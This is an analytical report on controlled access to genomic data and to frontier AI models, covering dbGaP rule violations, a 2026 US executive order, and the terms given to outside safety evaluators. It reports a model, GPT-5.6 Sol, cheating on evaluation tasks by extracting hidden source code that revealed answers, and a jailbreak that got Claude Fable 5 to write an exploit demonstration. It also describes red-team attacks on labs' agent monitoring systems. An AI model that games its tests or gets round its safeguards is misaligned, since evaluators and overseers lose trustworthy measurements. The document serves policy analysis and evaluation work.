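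The project dropped the licence in December 2004. According to KEI, the licence had made the data hard to spread, and many participants thought it had served its purpose. This makes sense, because publishing the map blocked patents on its contents, so the licence mattered most while the map was incomplete.

Patent bans have lasted longer in projects that already vet their users. The Parkinson's disease programme of the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, a venture between NIH and drug companies, requires users to agree not to patent discoveries made with its data unless its governing committees allow an exception. Those users have to sign an agreement anyway, so the extra clause adds little burden. HapMap, by contrast, had put conditions on access to data that it wanted everyone to have.

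### How controlled access works

Data that could reveal something about an identifiable person need a gate in any case. At NIH's dbGaP database, access works roughly as follows.

1. **Application.** The lead scientist submits a request with a statement of the planned research. It names a senior IT official who can vouch for the institution's security. A signing official, someone with the authority to bind the institution legally, is responsible on the institution's side.
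2. **Committee review.** A data access committee compares the plan with the limits that came with the data. Some donors agreed to any research, others only to research on one disease or by non-profit bodies.
3. **Signed agreement.** The scientist and the institution accept a Data Use Certification. It is a contract with the US government, as *A FAIR guide for data providers* explains.
4. **Approved use.** The scientist may use the data only for the stated purpose, along with staff and trainees under the scientist's direct supervision. Duties across NIH's data platforms include not re-identifying participants and not sharing logins (*Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*).
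5. **Renewal or closure.** Approval lasts for a set period, normally a year, and the scientist then renews it or closes the project. New research aims need fresh approval, and a scientist who changes employer has to close the project and apply again.

The review can be quick. For data from the GAIN partnership, the committee approved 749 of the 945 requests it received through 2011. Its median time to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011.

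A scientist who needs data from several places has to deal with each committee's own forms and conditions. In *Toward Ethical Provenance Tracking*, Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work by comparing 29 access agreements from research consortia around the world. They identified the most common legal elements, looked at how the agreements handled each one, and wrote 15 model clauses to match. Members of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, refined the wording in three online discussions.

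NIH's agreement illustrates what such contracts have to settle. It covers the permitted purpose, who may use the data, onward sharing, security, breach reporting, publication dates and what happens when a user moves. Standard wording would save lawyers time on all of these, but committees would still have to judge each application separately.

### What NIH did when users broke the rules

By 2014, dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data (Paltoo and colleagues, *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions*, 2014). From 2007 to July 1, 2018, NIH approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, or 0.1% of approved requests (NIH, *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*).

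NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case. Seven involved data submission, 24 involved research or access, two involved security, and five involved publication embargoes. About a third began with a mistake by NIH's staff, committees or software. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

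NIH suspended users for a fixed period in 14 cases.

| What the user did | Suspension | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users | One month | 1 |
| Put data on a cloud platform when the security rules did not yet allow it | Two months | 1 |
| Did research outside the approved purpose | Three months | 5 |
| Posted information about participants on a public website | Three months | 1 |
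| Did unapproved research that also broke the limits attached to the data | Six months | 2 |
| Uploaded data to a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them | Six months | 1 |
| Published or presented before an embargo ended | Six months | 3 |

NIH punished early publication more heavily than publicly posting participants' information, even though it says that embargo violations do not affect participants' protection. It may have wanted to reassure data producers.

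The best-known embargo case dates from 2009, when a research team withdrew a paper from *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, because the team had used dbGaP data before the embargo ended. One entry in NIH's list fits this case, although it doesn't name the journal or the scientists. In that entry, NIH suspended the user's access to all dbGaP data for six months, confirmed that the user had destroyed the downloaded files, and asked the user's institution for a report. NIH also quickly published an editorial in the same journal about the importance of embargoes.

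Of the other two suspensions, one followed a second early paper and the other followed a conference talk. The remaining two embargo cases were closer to accidents. In one, a trainee submitted a conference abstract too early, and NIH found out when the trainee asked how to acknowledge the data. The trainee withdrew the abstract. In the other, a data producer had left the embargo at the system's default of zero months when it should have been twelve. Another scientist then submitted a paper in good faith, and the producer let it go ahead. NIH changed the default to twelve months.

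### What deterred breaches

The 0.1% rate includes only the violations that NIH found out about, so it may understate how often users broke the rules. Users must report their own breaches within 24 hours, but a scientist who runs an extra analysis on an approved data set without reporting it may never be noticed. GAIN's rate was higher, at about 1%, with eight incidents through 2011 and 749 approved requests. Most of the incidents were procedural, and none exposed a participant's confidential data.

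NIH also gave users little visible reason to report mistakes that nobody else had noticed. One scientist who noticed that a project had gone beyond its approved purpose and told NIH got a three-month suspension. Others got the same suspension for the same violation, with no mention in their entries that they had reported it themselves. The entries on the list are short, though, and may leave out reasons for leniency or severity.

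Embargoes are easier to police because breaking one means publishing, and the data's producers are likely to read the paper. Journals can also take away most of the credit for being first by withdrawing the paper, which a six-month suspension doesn't do. Scientists generally seem to take journals' demands seriously. In *Codifying Collegiality*, a survey of life scientists, 92% said they always supplied detailed methods when a journal required it, and 90% said they always deposited data in an outside repository when required. The true rates are probably lower, because people tend to overstate their compliance in such surveys.

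Funders played a smaller part in enforcement than their power would suggest. They had used grants to impose rapid data release, yet none of the 38 entries mentions a lost grant or a fine. NIH relied on suspending access, which hurts a laboratory that uses dbGaP constantly but hardly matters to one that already has the data it needs. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA 2022) urged NIH to adopt audits and "stringent civil and criminal penalties" for violations of its data-sharing policy.

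Many of the cases were honest errors that no penalty would have prevented, and correcting them could destroy the work of people who had done nothing wrong. When one institution submitted data from a participant who had withdrawn from its study, 49 approved users had to destroy their copies and all the analyses they had made with them. Better defaults and automatic checks were more useful than penalties, and NIH added several.

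### Tighter rules since 2025

NIH has since done more to keep risky users out. In January 2025 it began requiring institutions that seek or renew access to meet a stricter federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data. The second rule is based on an institution's location, not its record, so it excludes many scientists who have never broken an agreement.

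UK Biobank had a much more serious breach in 2026. News broke in April that someone had offered its half a million volunteers' health data for sale on an Alibaba-owned Chinese shopping platform. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank suspended access for about half a year. That is as long as the harshest suspension on NIH's list, and it applied even to researchers who had followed every rule. A signed agreement is a weak deterrent to someone willing to sell the data, since losing access matters little once they have a copy.

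On October 22, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced that an independent security company had confirmed that its research platform met security requirements. In mid-November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the British government and the national bodies that control health data. It planned to let researchers back in phases and check the identity, qualifications and data management of scientists and institutions. Caixin also reported plans for active monitoring and tougher penalties, so that UK Biobank would rely less on users to report themselves.

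## Government testers and the 30-day window

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use AI models that private companies had built with their own money, whereas in genomics it had mostly controlled access to data it had helped pay for. It relied on mandatory export controls and on Executive Order 14409, a voluntary scheme that President Donald Trump signed on June 2.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

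Section 3 of the order deals with early access. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of departments and agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a process that works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
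2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

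The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind over biological risks, so the order might not cover a model that its developer considers too dangerous for general use.

Keeping the benchmark classified prevents developers from tuning a model to stay just under the threshold, and attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats rival developers alike. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision and provides no appeal.

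The order also doesn't limit the government to testing. It leaves the rules on use, confidentiality and security to the agencies designing the framework. The NSA may want a powerful hacking model for its own operations. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos against adversaries, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House. Since the 30 days apply only to models that the NSA's director designates, the agency has some reason to designate many models.

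Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section may "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as their legal basis for blocking a release, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models. Insurance Journal (2026) described the clause as a declaration that the US was not creating a licensing regime, which is broader than the actual wording. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

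### When the 30 days begin and end

The government's 30-day window runs before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. Many accounts, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) and the Chatham House commentary, placed it before public release instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the timing correctly.

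The difference can add weeks to the public's wait. Suppose a developer releases a covered model to the government on September 1, to trusted partners on October 1, and to the public on November 1. The public gets the model 61 days after the government does. Under the common misreading, the public would have had it on October 1. The order sets no length for the partners' access window, so the total wait has no upper limit.

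Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week of access and still be within the order's terms. If the government's access overlaps with the developer's own safety testing, it need not delay the launch.

The 30-day window was a compromise between the 90 days allowed by an earlier draft of the order and the 14 days that some in industry wanted. Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, which compared the two versions, regards the cut to 30 days as a minor win for the technology industry because the rest of the order is substantially the same.

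A 90-day window would have covered nearly two 49-day release cycles, while a 14-day window would have covered 29% of one. Outside evaluators usually need more than three weeks to design new methods, so in 14 days the government could probably have run only tests it had already built. That might be enough for a standing benchmark, but not for investigating an unexpected ability. The 30-day window is nine days longer than three weeks.

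### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

The first real test of government control came on June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with reduced safeguards. The agencies had not yet finished designing the process.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

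At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

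Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. According to AsiaOne, he told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from an American research non-profit, is more sympathetic to the government. It notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If users could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the model would pose much the same danger. This is a good argument for being able to intervene, but it depends on how much the bypass unlocked. According to Anthropic's evidence, it unlocked only abilities attackers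 could already get elsewhere.

The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so nobody outside the government could tell what standard it was applying. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A bypass like the one in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first criterion.

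The restrictions came off in stages over the next three weeks. During the same period, OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-5.6 models.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Generally available | A small number of Glasswing partners | Unreleased; OpenAI is previewing it to officials |
| June 12 | Offline | Offline | Unreleased |
| June 26 | Offline | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
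| July 1 | Generally available | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Limited preview |

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 companies and institutions would get access, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The approved organisations were all American. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month.

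Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. This makes some sense, because the government could restrict Mythos 5 to a list of known organisations, while Fable 5 was for everyone. But it meant that ordinary programmers waited longer than selected companies, even though their model had stronger safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

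### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI's launch came closer to the sequence in the executive order. The company had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer.

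Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

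OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were participating, but AsiaOne and Axios both reported that the government approved the customers. Only approval would give the government a veto over OpenAI's choices. The press reports are more plausible, since OpenAI had planned a broad launch and had little reason to limit itself to 20 customers.

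The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after limited access began. Together with the earlier month of previews, that made about six weeks, most of a 49-day release cycle. But only the twelve days clearly delayed public access, because OpenAI was still testing and preparing the model during at least part of the earlier month.

OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, did not reach the most serious cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government may have had other evidence or a lower tolerance for risk, but outsiders can't tell which because there is no public threshold.

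### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners, who often included major business customers. On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other entities could use the newest models. Its report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter.

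A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：特朗普政府加强AI模型发布管控，科技巨头话语权遭削弱* (2026). The official said that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary, and that each company alone decides when and how widely to release a model.

That denial is hard to reconcile with other officials' statements. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). His June 26 letter had permitted certain partners to use Mythos 5. Those approvals ended a mandatory restriction, so the official may have been describing only the voluntary process. Even if so, a company that has just watched a competitor lose its main product for 19 days may not feel free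 to refuse a request.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument at length. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Its main objection is that nobody can check the government's choices. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly gives one political party's committee early access before an election and refuses the other's. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened.

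The government's dispute with Anthropic gives some basis for suspecting favouritism. In March, after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides were still in court when the government imposed the export controls. But the White House also restricted OpenAI, which had signed its own defence contract, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain all the restrictions.

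Companies hoping for early access to AI models had no guide to what reviewers would check or which agreement to sign, unlike scientists applying for data from dbGaP. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

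### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through it with staff from leading technology companies.

The framework would reportedly exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. Open models were cheaper and less capable than the best American closed models at the time, and the administration did not want heavy rules to make the US lose its lead over China.

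As a security measure, the exemption makes sense only while that gap lasts. When Fable 5 caused alarm, Anthropic could switch it off within hours. A developer can't switch off weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed model of equal ability. A better rule would exempt only models below the cyber threshold, whether their weights are open or closed.

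More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They complained that secrecy helps the biggest labs, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies that have read the rules can prepare the right tests and plan a launch date around the review, while smaller developers have to guess. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

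The advantage is probably modest for now, since few small companies build models near the frontier and the reported exemption would cover those that release their weights. It would grow if a smaller company developed a closed model strong enough to qualify. Publishing the procedure would remove most of the problem, and the government could still keep the benchmark questions secret. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported.

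The administration then turned to other commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focuses on independent audits and internal controls. On December 4, the White House said developers had committed to setting minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and to hiring an external auditor to verify their models' safety, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

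Auditors could take over some of the checking that government testers do now, particularly for risks other than hacking. But they can't replace the government's knowledge of secret threats, and a company that hires its own auditor has more influence over the terms.

### Testing agreements in the US and the UK

Government institutes were testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, works with developers under voluntary agreements. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give NIST their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't require the results to be public and didn't include every frontier developer.

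Access after release is a useful part of these agreements because it lets testers check the version customers use and examine changes to the safeguards. In June, for example, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. If its access had ended at launch, it would have had no right to test the new classifier.

Executive Order 14409 gave the central role to national security agencies instead. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that this followed lobbying by officials who wanted those agencies in charge. Days after the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

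Publication of the test results then depended on the companies. On June 30, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but the public learned of the government's finding from the company whose product had been tested. A developer would have little reason to announce a bad result.

After the June restrictions, Anthropic offered the government more than its earlier arrangements had provided. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These additions are useful because testers with too little computing power or technical help may not be able to use all the time they get.

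The UK AI Security Institute also works with developers by agreement. Its part in testing Fable 5 shows that an American company can give a foreign government's testers access before the public gets it. But the June directive applied to those testers too, because it covered every foreign national. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. British findings can also help American officials, because the two countries' institutes may use different methods and notice different problems.

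### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it do so to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these demands with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

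The Commission's power to request access is closer to an inspection power than to an access window. The Commission must explain each request and set a date for the developer to provide access. The Act doesn't reserve a fixed number of days before every launch, so an evaluation might begin only after people are using the model.

American export controls could also block the EU's access. In early June, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access days later because of the export control directive. If the US imposed a similar ban now, a company could face a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it.

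### Arguments for and against a government window

A government testing window lets officials look for dangerous abilities while a developer can still fix the model or delay its launch. It can also give defenders time to prepare. Recalling a model after launch is much more disruptive. Anthropic said the government's action had recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

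Fable 5 also shows the limits of testing before launch. Government testers had access for weeks, yet the controls came three days after release because someone else had reported a bypass. A few dozen experts can't try everything that millions of users will. A 30-day window should catch large and obvious dangers, but governments will still need a way to respond to those found later.

OpenAI objected to the limits on its customers, saying the process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives similarly complained that the ban on Anthropic's models had taken the best models away from defenders. Many of them worked for companies that use or sell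 such models, but they have a point, since defenders without access can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

Sacks warned that restricting access to advanced models would depart from the strategy the US needs to win the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). His objection is stronger against long or unpredictable delays than against a month of testing that runs alongside the developer's own. Chatham House criticizes restrictions just before release because they don't slow the development of more powerful models. A developer can keep using a model internally and start training its successor while the public waits.

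The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would give attackers a valuable target. The Center for American Progress thinks the scheme isn't really voluntary. Both criticisms may be right, because the leading American developers have much to lose by refusing, while a foreign developer may ignore the scheme.

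Much of the disagreement is about who decides and under what rules. OpenAI spent a month previewing GPT-5.6 to officials before it objected to the customer limits. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies were pressing for a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing recipients with "No law. No process. No oversight."

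The case for early government testing is much stronger than the case for letting officials choose a developer's customers. Testing needs only a small group of experts and can overlap with work the developer is already doing. Choosing customers gives officials power over which companies get a commercial advantage, so it needs published criteria and a way to appeal. The order combines the two in one voluntary framework, which makes it harder for a developer to accept the testing and refuse the rest.

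## Outside safety evaluators: time, depth and freedom to publish

Outside safety evaluators do much the same work as government testers but have far less leverage. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could do serious damage on their own, can't fine a company or make it switch a model off. The developer decides whether METR gets access, for how long and how much it sees. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access and usage credits, which it also uses for its own research. That gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

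### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. They divide information into four types: the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the safety measures. Time ranges from no access before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days.

Evaluators with no early access have to test the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and its usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests. By the time they find anything dangerous, customers already have access to the model.

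Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suitable releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with training snapshots, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and the option to turn filters off | Mostly minimal, such as the system prompt and assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
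| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, with full access to internal states and safety classifiers | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models with step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the results |

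Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable now, because hosted access and confidentiality agreements can contain most of the risk. Companies had already offered parts of it at various times. They consider AL3 more speculative. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no company appeared to have allowed evaluators more than 20 business days.

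The first two levels, AL1 and AL2, differ little in how much time they give evaluators. Both set a minimum of 20 business days, although AL1 is described as leaving evaluators too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones. Evaluators who had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less time than even AL1 requires, so AL1 was better than some leading developers' actual practice.

Matching the access level to the release is also partly circular. The developer has to decide whether a model is a minor update before the evaluators start, but a large part of the evaluators' job is to find out how much more capable the model has become. A cautious developer could start at AL2 and reduce access only if early results were reassuring.

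### How weak access produces wrong answers

Suppose a new model can carry out a particular cyberattack from start to finish in one attempt out of 500. An evaluator can run 300 attempts in a week. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.998 to the power of 300, or about 55%. The evaluator will probably report that the model can't do it, while an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts can expect about ten successes.

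If the evaluator has only the commercial version, which refuses four out of five requests, just 60 of the 300 attempts test the model's ability, and the chance of missing the attack rises to 89%.

| Version tested | Chance of missing the attack in one week | Chance of missing it in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 89% | 62% |
| Safeguards off | 55% | 9% |

In this example, one week without safeguards is worth more than four weeks with them. The calculation probably understates the value of time, because a good evaluator learns from failures and changes methods instead of repeating the same attempt 1,200 times.

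Poor access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Say an evaluator sets 40 hacking tasks and treats a success rate of 50% as a warning sign. The model appears to solve 24 of them, or 60%, but in ten of those it found the answer in a file the evaluator had failed to protect. Excluding those ten, it solved 14 out of 40, or 35%. An evaluator with enough time would read the transcripts, fix the tasks and run them again, but one with only a few days may report the 60%.

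METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

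METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion less independent than one based on a successful test. METR's claim was also weaker than OpenAI's, because METR put the model below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put it below the lower "High" threshold.

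Deeper access alone might not have fixed the measurement, since METR already had a version of the model without safeguards and could read its raw reasoning. METR needed harder tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and those take time to build.

### The terms evaluators have had

Evaluators' work for developers in 2025 and 2026 ranged from quick tests of a single model to reviews of a company's internal controls.

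| Model or system | Evaluator | Report date, and time allowed where stated | What the evaluator could use or see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | August 2025 | The model's reasoning; an assurance about OpenAI's own results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | 2025; less than a week | The model before launch, without white-box access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 2025 | Sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement |
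| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | March 2026 | Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | METR | March 2026; three weeks | Some of the internal monitoring and security systems |
| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | 2026; an exercise covering February to March | The models' reasoning; non-public evidence about the companies' controls |
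| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | June 2026 | The final model and a "railfree" version without safeguards; raw reasoning; answers to a risk questionnaire |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | September 2026 | The model before launch |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents | METR and Redwood Research | October 2026; three weeks | The internal monitoring system |

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was generous by past standards but still black-box. METR's summary doesn't include how many days the access lasted, so readers can't tell whether it met the 20-day standard.

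The longest stated periods are for tests of monitoring systems rather than new models. METR's *Updates* page reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both. A company can schedule such a test well away from a launch, which may be why these testers got more time.

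METR is publishing fewer tests of individual models. Its list has nine reports from 2025 and two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the 2025 reports had no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series. Evaluators can test models with downloadable weights without permission, but only after release.

### What the EU code of practice requires

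The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains detailed rules on outside evaluation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before launching a model, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, where they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. In return, the company must give them:

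- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal states, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests;
- enough computing power and engineering support.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. This prevents it from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass them.

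The code gives 20 business days only as an example, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple, established test. Five days for a new kind of model would be harder to defend.

The duty to use outside evaluators before launch has two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The second is for a company that can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

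Claude Opus 5 shows how a developer might use the first exception. Anthropic described it in July 2026 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, with no new concerning alignment properties. That description would help a company argue for the exception, but wouldn't be enough. The code compares models on each systemic risk separately, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at biology.

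The rules on versions without safeguards are firmer after launch. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must also share the reasoning of both versions where available. The exception for similarly safe models still applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and can provide access through an API or on their own premises.

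This is the wrong way round for preventing harm, because findings made after launch come too late to affect the decision to launch.

The European Commission may get deeper access for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft EU rules in April that would give the Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. The institute argues that testing through an API alone can't reveal some systemic risks. If the Commission can inspect the weights while the developer's chosen evaluators see only the model's outputs, the two could reach different conclusions about the same model.

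### The AEF-1 standard

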